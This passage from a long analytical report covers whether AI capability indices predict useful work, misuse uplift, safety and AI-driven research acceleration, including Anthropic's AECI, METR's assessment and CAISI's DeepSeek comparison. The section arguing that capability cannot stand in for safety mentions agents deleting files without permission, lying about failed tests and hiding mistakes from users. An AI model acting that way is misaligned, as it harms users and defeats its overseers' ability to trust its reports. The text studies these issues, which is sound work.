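| 25 | 0.59 to 0.91 | 0.01 to 0.69 |
| 50 | 0.67 to 0.88 | 0.14 to 0.61 |

A study of 13 similar models could therefore easily find no relationship even if the index was a good predictor over a wider range. These intervals also treat the models as independent, so they are too narrow for a sample with several versions of the same model.

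### Tests that imitate work

Several recent benchmarks consist of tasks that look like paid work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval, whose tasks come from experts in 44 occupations, and APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. In both, the model gets one set of instructions and hands in one result. It can't ask the client what they meant, and it doesn't need to know the company's policies or history.

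Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but do not measure the correlation. Another Epoch AI article, *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), calls the use of complex benchmarks to anticipate job automation "fundamentally flawed". The two views are compatible, because a benchmark could rank models correctly by usefulness and still be a poor predictor of when any of them could do a whole job.

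The occupational indices from Artificial Analysis also measure only simulated work, and they use no data on how much lawyers or accountants got done with each model.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) builds 226 benchmarks for specific work activities, partly from public data on how people use chatbots. Most of the benchmarks ranked models in a similar order. This is mildly encouraging for general indices, but language models graded all the answers, and biases they share could explain some of the agreement. The usage data covered only about 7% of work activities, so the benchmarks for the rest used synthetic requests. On 20 activities with both kinds of data, the synthetic and real results had an average rank correlation of 0.67.

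Simulated people can also distort the results. Caban cites an experiment in which AI agents handled retail customers' requests, with a language model playing the customer. The agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The agents did worse on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones with simulated customers than with real ones.

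### Real freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes closer to real work. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. According to Brand and Burnham, the projects took an average of 29 hours and cost the clients about $600. Human evaluators compare the AI system's work with what the freelancer delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good.

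When *Remote Labor Index* (2025) came out, no system had an automation rate above 3%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives more recent results. The project counts in the table below are calculated from the rates.

| System | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.25% | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 2.08% | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.50% | 6 |
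| Manus 1.6 Max | 2.92% | 7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

A capability index would probably correlate well with these rates, but so would a list of release dates, since the three newest models did best. Many of the differences that could show which predictor is better are very small. For example, Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects. Even if Opus 4.8 succeeded on all of GPT-5.5's projects and five more, chance would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time. The 18-project gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is much harder to explain by chance, but Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the others had $50.

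The test setup also changed over time. Early evaluations had a one-hour limit and little relevant software. The newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised drafts. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% must therefore come from better conditions, and no score for the model alone could predict that part.

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the systems well, with a correlation of 0.90, but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, two to three times the human evaluators' figures. It had matched the human evaluators on the older models used to calibrate it. Using it to measure the outcome would have led researchers to greatly overestimate how much real work a given rise in an index brings.

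The RLI uses real projects, but no client was waiting for the AI's version. It also selects work that evaluators can assess by looking or listening, so it is better evidence about AI performance in design than in accounting. AI systems were no less successful on projects that took people longer, which suggests that METR's time horizon would be a poor summary of AI performance on this kind of work.

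### Productivity trials

A trial can measure what people get done with a model's help. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to use one of 13 models or no AI. Their tasks, such as revising a financial report or analysing an experiment, took 26 minutes on average. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and another $15 if expert graders gave it at least 5 out of 7.

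Access to any model raised base earnings from $0.69 to $1.24 a minute. Newer models saved more time, with each later year of release cutting the time by about 8% (*p* ≈ 0.04). That *p*-value implies a 95% interval from almost nothing to about 15%. A tenfold increase in training compute cut the time by about 6%, but the interval runs from a 16% decrease to a 6% increase (*p* ≈ 0.31). Merali attributes 56% of the yearly improvement to compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the data are too noisy to support that precise a split.

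The trial had only about 36 people per model, if the groups were equal. If the time people take on the same task varies by about 60% from person to person, each group's average would have a standard error of about 10%, which is more than the effect of a year's progress. A single trial of this size can show that newer models help more, but it can't reliably rank the 13 models.

More surprisingly, people using AI averaged about 4.35 out of 7 for quality whichever model they had. Graders also marked the models' own answers to the analytical and writing tasks, produced without human involvement. A tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by 0.51 points, and the best models averaged more than 6. Merali concludes that users of the strongest models made the output worse. They may instead have given the models poorer instructions than the AI-only runs had. Either way, an index of what models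 can do alone could have predicted the AI-only grades well without predicting the assisted grades at all.

Merali tested release date and compute, but not an index. Anyone with the data could repeat the analysis with ECI scores, though 13 models are probably too few to show whether the ECI adds any information beyond release date. The participants used a simple chat interface with limited tools, so the results may not apply to today's agents.

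Studies of programmers give mixed evidence on whether models with higher benchmark scores are more useful. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), people completed the fewest tasks with CodeLlama-7b models and the most with GPT-3.5 models, in line with the models' benchmark scores. But the gaps in productivity did not match the gaps in scores, and the paper suggests that beyond a certain point, better scores may bring little practical benefit. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) reports no benefit from better scores. Both findings could hold if weak models limit programmers' output, but programmers with stronger models are limited by something else, such as reviews or decisions about what to build.

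### What people choose

Usage data covers far more people than a trial can, but people may choose a model that doesn't help them get more done. In *The RealHumanEval*, programmers' preferences did not always match their performance.

*Copilot Arena* (2025) recorded which of two code suggestions developers chose while doing their own work. Its ranking of 10 models had a correlation of 0.1 or less with most fixed coding benchmarks, but 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's coding ratings. Ten models are too few to establish that the fixed benchmarks agree less with developers' choices than Chatbot Arena does. The approximate intervals are −0.57 to 0.69 for a correlation of 0.1 and −0.02 to 0.90 for 0.62, so they overlap widely.

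In a preliminary paper, Caoui (2025) analyses users' choices between pairs of chatbot answers and finds that perceived quality is strongly associated with benchmark performance. Users' tastes in tone, length and formatting also varied a lot, so two people could prefer different models even if they agreed about which was more capable.

Purchases also depend on price. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied model use through Microsoft Azure and OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. No model dominated across all uses, and the demand for intelligence varied widely between applications. Open models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. A cheap model can therefore be popular without being very capable, so its popularity would be poor evidence against an index that ranked it low.

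### The missing test for useful work

No published study seems to have tested whether an aggregate index predicts measured work across many models, and whether it does so better than release date. A company whose coding tool already offers many models could run such a study. It could randomly assign a model to each team that agreed to take part, switch the model every two weeks, and hide its name. The outcome might be the number of code changes per hour of staff time that are still in use 60 days later, with checking and repairs counted as staff time.

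The study would need at least 25 models, with several released in the same few months so that release date could not explain all the differences between them. The researchers would first publish predictions based on the index, release date, price and a single coding test. If the index predicted no better than the coding test, a software company would have no reason to prefer the index, though it could still be useful for other jobs.

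Even an accurate prediction of a model's average performance would not be enough to decide whether to use it. Suppose two models each succeed on 80% of tasks, but one fails only on tasks with large tables while the other fails at random. A company can give the tasks with large tables to people and trust the first model with the rest, but someone has to check everything the second model does. Prunty and colleagues argue that a less capable system with predictable failures can be easier to deploy than a more capable one with unpredictable failures. They present their own capability profiles as a way to choose what to pilot, not as a replacement for piloting.

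### Whether a general score predicts help with misuse

For biological or cyber misuse, the relevant outcome is how much more a person could do with the model than without it. Nobody can ethically measure this with real attacks, so researchers use harmless tasks that require similar skills.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial is better evidence about practical help than a written exam, because laboratory work also takes manual skill and troubleshooting.

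The trial tested whether AI assistance helps novices, but not whether that help increases with a model's general score, and AI models have improved a lot since mid-2025. A trial of this size could also miss a moderate effect. If the two groups were the same size and half the unassisted novices succeeded at a task, the assisted group's success rate would have to be about 16 percentage points higher for the difference to be statistically significant.

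No one seems to have directly tested whether an aggregate index predicts how much a model helps with misuse. Since benchmark scores tend to rise together, a model with a very high index probably knows more biology and finds more software flaws than one with a low index. The link between the index and actual help is less certain for biology, because a person still has to do the laboratory work and better answers might not lead to better results, as in Merali's trial. The link may be closer for cyberattacks, because an agent can carry out many of the steps itself.

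A low index is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because specialised models can score low overall. Suppose a model's results on nine general benchmarks each imply an ECI of 120, and its result on a cybersecurity benchmark implies 160 because the developer trained it heavily on finding software flaws. If all ten benchmarks count equally, its ECI is 124. A general-purpose model at 140 on all ten looks far more capable overall. But on a cybersecurity test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, the specialist's expected score is 73% and the general-purpose model's is 27%. Using the specialist's overall ECI of 124 in the formula would give a prediction of only 7%.

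Some biological models may have no ECI because they work on protein or DNA sequences and can't answer written questions. Two copies of a model could also have the same index even though one refuses dangerous requests and the other, after further training, answers them. Evaluators who want to assess a particular danger therefore need to test for it, with and without safeguards.

A direct study would assign each novice one of several models of widely varying general capability and measure their success on harmless stand-in tasks. It would compare how well the index, release date and a hazard-specific test predict that success, and it would include at least one model specialised in the field. Such a study would be expensive. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% between two models takes about 385 people per group, so comparing ten models would take almost 4,000. Researchers could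 estimate an overall trend with fewer people, or start with two or three models that are very far apart in capability.

### Why capability cannot stand in for safety

Some tests that developers call safety tests mostly measure capability. Ren and colleagues identified this problem in their 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. According to Desai and colleagues' summary of the paper, model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score.

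For example, a model that knows more will usually do better on a test of whether it repeats common myths, even if its developer has done nothing to make it more honest. The improvement is real and benefits users, but it does not show what the model would do if it knew the truth and had a reason to hide it.

Later work supports the warning for some tests but not for all. Desai and colleagues found that the only bias result in recent commercial releases is often accuracy on BBQ, the social bias test that ranks models much as reasoning tests do. A company could therefore report progress on bias when its model had mainly become better at reasoning. Other safety tests often ranked models differently even when they were meant to measure the same thing, so a low correlation with capability does not prove that a test measures safety well. The correlation can also change with the sample of models,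 as it did in *Safety, or Just Capability?*.

Even if capability and good behaviour were perfectly correlated among today's models, measuring one could not replace measuring the other, because capability is what a model can do and safety depends partly on what it tends to do. The two might rise together because the companies with the most capable models also spend the most on safety training. If someone retrained one of those models to ignore its safety rules, its behaviour would change a lot, but its index score might barely move. A model that hides its mistakes from users may also get better at this as it becomes more capable.

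A criterion test for safety would have to examine behaviour in ordinary use. Reviewers could check a random sample of agents' work, without knowing which model produced it, for serious unwanted actions such as deleting files without permission or lying about a failed test. They could then test whether safety benchmarks predicted the rate of such actions among models with similar index scores. The comparison would have to account for the work each model was given, since people may trust more capable models with harder tasks and wider access. If one session in 10,000 contained a serious incident, reviewers would also have to cover about a million sessions per model to estimate the rate to within 20%.

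## Using an index to detect accelerating progress

AI developers and governments want early warning if AI starts to speed up AI research. Better models could help researchers build even better ones, and this feedback loop might leave little time to test each model or agree on rules for it. Companies keep most details of their research secret, but they publish benchmark scores, so an index built from those scores could provide the warning if it starts to rise faster.

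Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, a model crosses a threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic uses the overall pace of progress as a way to rule out the second possibility. If capabilities aren't improving any faster, AI is probably not speeding up progress. This is a reasonable starting point, though AI could be offsetting a slowdown, for example if researchers had run out of easy ideas.

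The index can rise faster without a matching acceleration in capability. Even if capability is improving faster, the cause may be unrelated to AI doing research.

### Two lines and a ratio

The usual method uses only frontier models, which are those that had the highest score when they were released. The analyst picks a date, called the breakpoint, and fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it. The slope ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the slope did not change, and a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint.

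Suppose the best scores in six successive quarters are 100, 104, 108, 112, 116 and 126. To keep the arithmetic simple, each trend line runs straight from the first score it covers to the last.

| Breakpoint | Points per quarter before | Points per quarter after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third score (108) | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Fourth score (112) | 4 | 7 | 1.75 |
| Fifth score (116) | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |

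A company that has promised to act at a ratio of 2 would have to act if it put the breakpoint at the fifth score, but not if it put it at the fourth. Either choice is reasonable. The data contain one unusual score, 6 points above the old trend, and the ratio depends on how many quarters those 6 points are spread over. If *n* quarters have passed since the breakpoint, the ratio is 1 + 6/(4*n*).

A seventh score would help a lot. If it is 130, progress has gone back to 4 points a quarter after a single jump, and the ratio measured from the fifth score falls to 1.75. If it is 136, the ratio stays at 2.5 and is now based on two quarters of fast growth. But waiting for that score delays the warning by three months, which is a serious drawback when the aim is to warn early.

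Later breakpoints also make the ratio noisier. If the sixth score has a standard error of 2.5 points and the others are exact, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.7 with a break at the fifth score, and from 1.1 to 1.9 with a break at the third.

Software can choose the breakpoint that fits best, which stops people from picking the one that gives the answer they want. In this example it would choose the fifth score, because two lines that meet there pass exactly through all six points. However, the case for acceleration would still depend on the sixth score alone.

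### False alarms

Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated histories in which capabilities suddenly began to improve two, four or eight times as fast while benchmarks got harder at a steady rate. They generated benchmark scores for these histories, estimated capabilities from those scores, and fitted a breakpoint to the estimates.

With a moderate amount of noise, the method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months if every model had accelerated. Noise affected detection time the most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. An eightfold acceleration took about as long to detect as a doubling.

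In histories with no acceleration, the method falsely detected it 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and length of the data. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

The probability that an alarm is real depends on how likely a doubling was beforehand. If that likelihood is 10% and the method catches every real doubling, 1,000 situations would produce 100 true alarms and 342 false ones, so only 23% of the alarms would be real. Even at the lowest false alarm rate in the simulations, 44% would be real.

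The absence of an alarm is more informative. If the method missed a tenth of real doublings, only 10 of the 568 situations without an alarm would involve a doubling. This supports Anthropic's idea of using the measure to rule out acceleration.

### The bend in 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the method on real scores, it placed a breakpoint in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 afterwards, or roughly 8 and 16 points a year on today's ECI scale. The ratio of 1.95 was just below their threshold of 2, so strictly speaking the method did not detect an acceleration, although the shortfall is too small to change the conclusion.

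Epoch AI has since looked for a cause of the acceleration. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024, and Epoch fitted one line to the 13 reasoning models that advanced the frontier and another to the 10 non-reasoning models that did. The reasoning models improved by 14 ECI points a year and the others by 6. The reasoning line also starts almost 5 points above the other, which equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate. Scores therefore jumped as well as rising faster, and a method that fits only slopes can easily confuse the two.

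Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible trends in AI capabilities, ranging from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each trend to the early data, used it to predict the next six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures, including the ECI. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

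These curves are fairly similar over the past but give very different forecasts. The two-line account has progress moving to a faster pace and staying there, while the hyperbola has it continuing to speed up. The public ECI data up to August 2026 fit the two-line account better. Fable 5 set a record of 162.48 in June, and no model had beaten it two months later, when the line for reasoning models had passed 164.

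The 2024 bend also illustrates why a slope ratio near 2 isn't enough to conclude that AI is speeding up progress, since the ratio would be the same whether people or AI were responsible. People developed reasoning models, with little help from AI as far as anyone knows. Greater use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power per answer arrived at about the same time.

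### Anthropic's index and Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the AECI in the Mythos Preview card. The fit covered about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The public and internal scores were only sparsely linked.

Anthropic calculated the slope ratio by placing the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. With a break at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With a break at Opus 4.6, which came out two months before Mythos Preview, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4. The slopes before the break are almost the same, so the difference in ratios comes from the slopes after it. In the second case, that slope depends heavily on Mythos Preview's score, which was very uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model.

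The company did more to check this result than most index producers do. It removed groups of benchmarks and models, and refitted the index at each past release date using only the data available then, to see whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It reports the outcome somewhat inconsistently, describing the ratio as relatively stable in one passage but acknowledging in another that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data and method. The direction of the change seems more certain than its size.

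The measure had a limited role in the decision. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Its main reason was that the model, which staff had used extensively, did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The bend in the AECI led the company to investigate the cause. If a ratio of 2 had automatically triggered the threshold, the outcome would have depended on the choice of breakpoint.

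### From a jump to a trend

The next model's results did not resolve the question. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, published nine days later, placed it 1.0 points above the earlier trend of 13.6 points a year, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 did not affect the slope ratio, because the method uses only models that advance the frontier and Mythos Preview already had a higher score.

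*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a large speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed low catastrophic risks but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

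In September, the latest scores were still a weak basis for estimating the rate of progress. The interval for Mythos 5.1 was 11 points wide, equal to more than eight months of progress at the old rate.

The estimates rose during the autumn. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) cites speedups of at least 1.5 from the card for Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from the card for Haiku 5.5. METR then estimated 1.9. According to the website Globaia, the last increase came mainly from newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz thinks these internal models rule out a one-off step at Mythos Preview with no change in the underlying pace, which someone who looked only at public models could have argued for.

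A rough calculation supports that view. If Mythos Preview added a one-time jump of 5.8 points and progress otherwise continued at 13.6 points a year, the ratio a year after the breakpoint would be about 1 + 5.8/13.6, or 1.4. METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 is well above that.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main details. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of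 analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

That comparison period begins around the time of the 2024 bend, so METR's finding is an acceleration on top of the one Epoch found. Anyone who quotes "twice as fast" should also give the starting date.

### Whether capability sped up as much as the scores

The acceleration looks smaller outside Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Alternatively, competitors may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so their scores could make the earlier pace look too fast.

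Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check, again by drawing straight lines between endpoints, which here are the releases of Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026.

| ECI points per year | February 2024 to September 2025 | September 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Claude model | 12.9 | 22.4 | 1.7 |
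| Best model from any developer | 14.8 | 18.0 | 1.2 |

In September 2025 the best Claude model was 3 points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Fable 5 was in the lead. Some of Anthropic's acceleration therefore came from catching up with a competitor, which can't continue once it leads. The ratios also fall to 1.4 and 1.0 if the second period runs to mid-August, when Fable 5 still had the highest score, because ending a trend on the day of a big release makes it look steeper.

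The two indices may also differ because of their content. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation for the gap, but his best guess is that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while high-end maths has more influence on Epoch's. He would give more weight to Anthropic's, since coding agents matter more than maths for starting a feedback loop. This is a good argument if the aim is to detect automated research, but it means that the AECI could accelerate without a similar change in general capability.

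Anthropic chooses the benchmarks it tracks internally, and its researchers presumably try to improve the results on them. If they got better at this, the index would rise faster even if the models' usefulness elsewhere did not. The scale could also distort the slopes, since equal steps on it may not represent equal amounts of capability.

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far the findings apply to more complex real-world work. News coverage did not always keep this qualification. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens its summary with the claim that the company is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago.

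### Whether AI caused it

In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace of progress.

1. The company interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic considers this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details are commercially sensitive.

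2. The bend reflected work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution came from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect would show up only in its successors.

3. Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. The company estimated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

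4. Some staff had claimed early on that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company followed up, the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

The second reason is the weakest. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that if less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, we should expect an even larger one from Mythos Preview. The argument is about which model caused the acceleration, so it gives little comfort to anyone worried about a feedback loop.

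Redwood, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, also disputes the third reason. Its rough model is

pace of AI progress = 2/3 × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

where *L* is how many times faster staff would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do with it. The first part represents better algorithms, which Redwood thinks account for about two thirds of progress, and the second represents growth in training compute, which AI assistance leaves unchanged. The exponent is below 1 because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments. Redwood is unsure of its value and considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

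| Value of *L* | Pace with exponent 0.3 | Pace with exponent 0.55 | Pace with exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess at the true figure) | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 (Anthropic's survey, taken literally) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

With the middle exponent, a doubling requires a value of about 5, far less than the 40 or so that Anthropic's estimate implies. The two may be using "productivity" differently. Someone who finishes their current tasks four times as fast is not necessarily four times as useful, because AI help encourages people to take on tasks that weren't worth doing before. Redwood doubted that the true value was close to 4 and asked Anthropic to publish the survey's wording and its own model.

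By November, the evidence that AI was contributing to the acceleration was stronger. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

Even so, METR's central figures do not clearly put Anthropic over a threshold of doubling the pace of progress. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace by a factor of 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. At that share, the overall ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the pace. But Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as concluding from the report that Anthropic had already crossed the line for dramatic acceleration. Both readings are defensible because the policy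 gives doubling only as an example, and the uncertainty in every number is much larger than the difference between 1.7 and 2.

### What direct evidence adds

An index cannot separate AI assistance from other causes, so the attribution has to come from evidence about the research itself.

Compute is the easiest alternative explanation to check, because companies keep records of it. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Redwood's split between algorithms and compute suggests why this is believable, since compute alone would have had to grow about 3.7 times as fast as before to raise the overall pace to 1.9. However, Globaia reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it, which leaves a gap in the evidence.

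Staff time is harder to measure. Anthropic's survey on whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher had 18 participants. One thought it already could, and four gave it a 50% chance after three more months of work on the surrounding software. In a review published in May, METR (2026) said a similar survey in the company's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

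Measuring **research output** avoids relying on people's impressions, but someone has to decide what counts as output. Thomas Kwa infers how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from the growth in the code they merge (add to the company's shared software). Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and the other half on work that AI can't speed up. If each piece of code needed as much of that other work as before, code output could at most double, however fast the coding became. A much larger increase would suggest that AI was speeding up the other work too, or that researchers could produce more code without doing more of that work. It might also mean that much of the extra code was not worth writing. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

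An experiment would be more convincing than any of these. A company could give a new model to a random half of its research teams a month before the others and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which teams had it. The study would miss benefits that spread between teams, and a month may be too short for research to yield useful results. But it would measure the effect of AI directly, without relying on a survey or a guessed exponent.

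Outsiders currently have to take much of the direct evidence on trust. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions, which is much better than having only Anthropic's word. Still, readers can check the argument from the AECI much more easily than the stronger, direct evidence.

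### Setting the alarm

A company or government that wants to use the slope ratio as a warning could reduce some of these problems.

1. *Fix the method before the next model arrives.* This includes the breakpoint, the list of benchmarks and the ratio that counts as an alarm. The analyst should also publish the results for neighbouring breakpoints, as Anthropic did.

2. *Include unreleased models.* Anthropic began using Mythos Preview widely inside the company on 24 February, six weeks before announcing it. A government that relied on public scores would have lost those six weeks, in addition to the two or three months the method needs.

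3. *Match the response to the error rate.* With false alarms as common as in Epoch's simulations, an alarm is a good reason to send in evaluators and a poor reason to halt development. Stronger measures should depend on what the evaluators find about the cause.

4. *Arrange access in advance.* METR's assessment took eleven weeks. If progress really has doubled, models will improve in that time by as much as they used to in about five months, so it would be better to have evaluators already in place when the alarm goes off.

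## Using an index to compare countries and set regulatory thresholds

On 1 May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. Estimates like this matter to US policymakers. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) listed "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies were adopting Chinese models, and it recommended building an American alternative. Governments could also use an index to decide which models need extra safeguards, though the case for this use is weaker.

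### How CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. It kept two from developers to prevent training on the tasks. These were PortBench, CAISI's own software test, and a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside organisations may have seen. To compare V4 Pro with earlier models, CAISI used a larger dataset of 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

CAISI fitted the simplest form of IRT to the results on individual tasks. This form uses the ECI's formula without slopes, so it assumes that every task separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicts well. If two models attempt the same tasks, the one with the higher weighted success rate always gets the higher capability estimate, and the curve affects only how far apart the two estimates are.

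The weights therefore matter. CAISI gave each domain equal weight and divided that weight equally among the domain's benchmarks. The table averages its results the same way.

| Domain | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber (1 benchmark) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering (2) | 79.5% | 69.5% | 59% |
| Natural sciences (2) | 87.5% | 81.5% | 82% |
| Abstract reasoning (1) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
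| Maths (3) | 98.3% | 93.7% | 96.3% |
| Average of the domains | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% |
| CAISI's capability score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 ± 46, so its difference from V4 Pro is within the margin of error. CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the 285 cyber challenges and used IRT to estimate its results on the rest.

Opus 4.6 stays ahead of V4 Pro under almost any reasonable weighting. Reversing their order would require cutting the weights of cyber, software and abstract reasoning from 20% each to about 3%. But the size of the lead depends on which tests are included. Without the two held-out tests, Opus 4.6's average lead over V4 Pro falls from 7.7 percentage points to 4.0, and GPT-5.5's falls from 20 to 13. DeepSeek may have trained heavily for the public tests, or the held-out tests may happen to need skills that V4 Pro lacks. The scores alone aren't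 enough to tell which explanation is right.

The small number of models is another reason for caution. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than the exams for which psychologists developed standard IRT tools. Those tools also often assume that test-takers' abilities are spread smoothly, whereas AI models' capabilities may form clusters.

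### What a gap of 460 points means

According to CAISI, every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro therefore multiply the odds by

3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

The earlier figure of 14 for the same gap comes from CAISI's July report, which implies a multiplier of √10, or about 3.16, for every 200 points. The May report rounded this to 3. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the gap could plausibly be between 420 and 500 points, which gives an overall multiplier between 10 and 16.

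Odds are easy to confuse with probabilities. A chart caption in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes 400 points as a tenfold jump in the probability of solving a task. That is impossible if the weaker model already succeeds 20% of the time. With a multiplier of 12.5, the probabilities are:

| V4 Pro's chance on a task | GPT-5.5's chance on the same task |
|---|---|
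| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 58% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The multiplier applies to the odds of success on each task, not to the score on a whole benchmark. Suppose V4 Pro has a 90% chance on half of a benchmark's tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, for an average of 50%. With 12.5 times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 would average 79%, which is less than four times V4 Pro's odds on the benchmark as a whole. These averages are close to the actual results on ARC-AGI-2 (46% and 79%) and PortBench (44% and 78%). Applying the multiplier to the whole-benchmark score would have predicted a much larger difference.

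### Turning points into months

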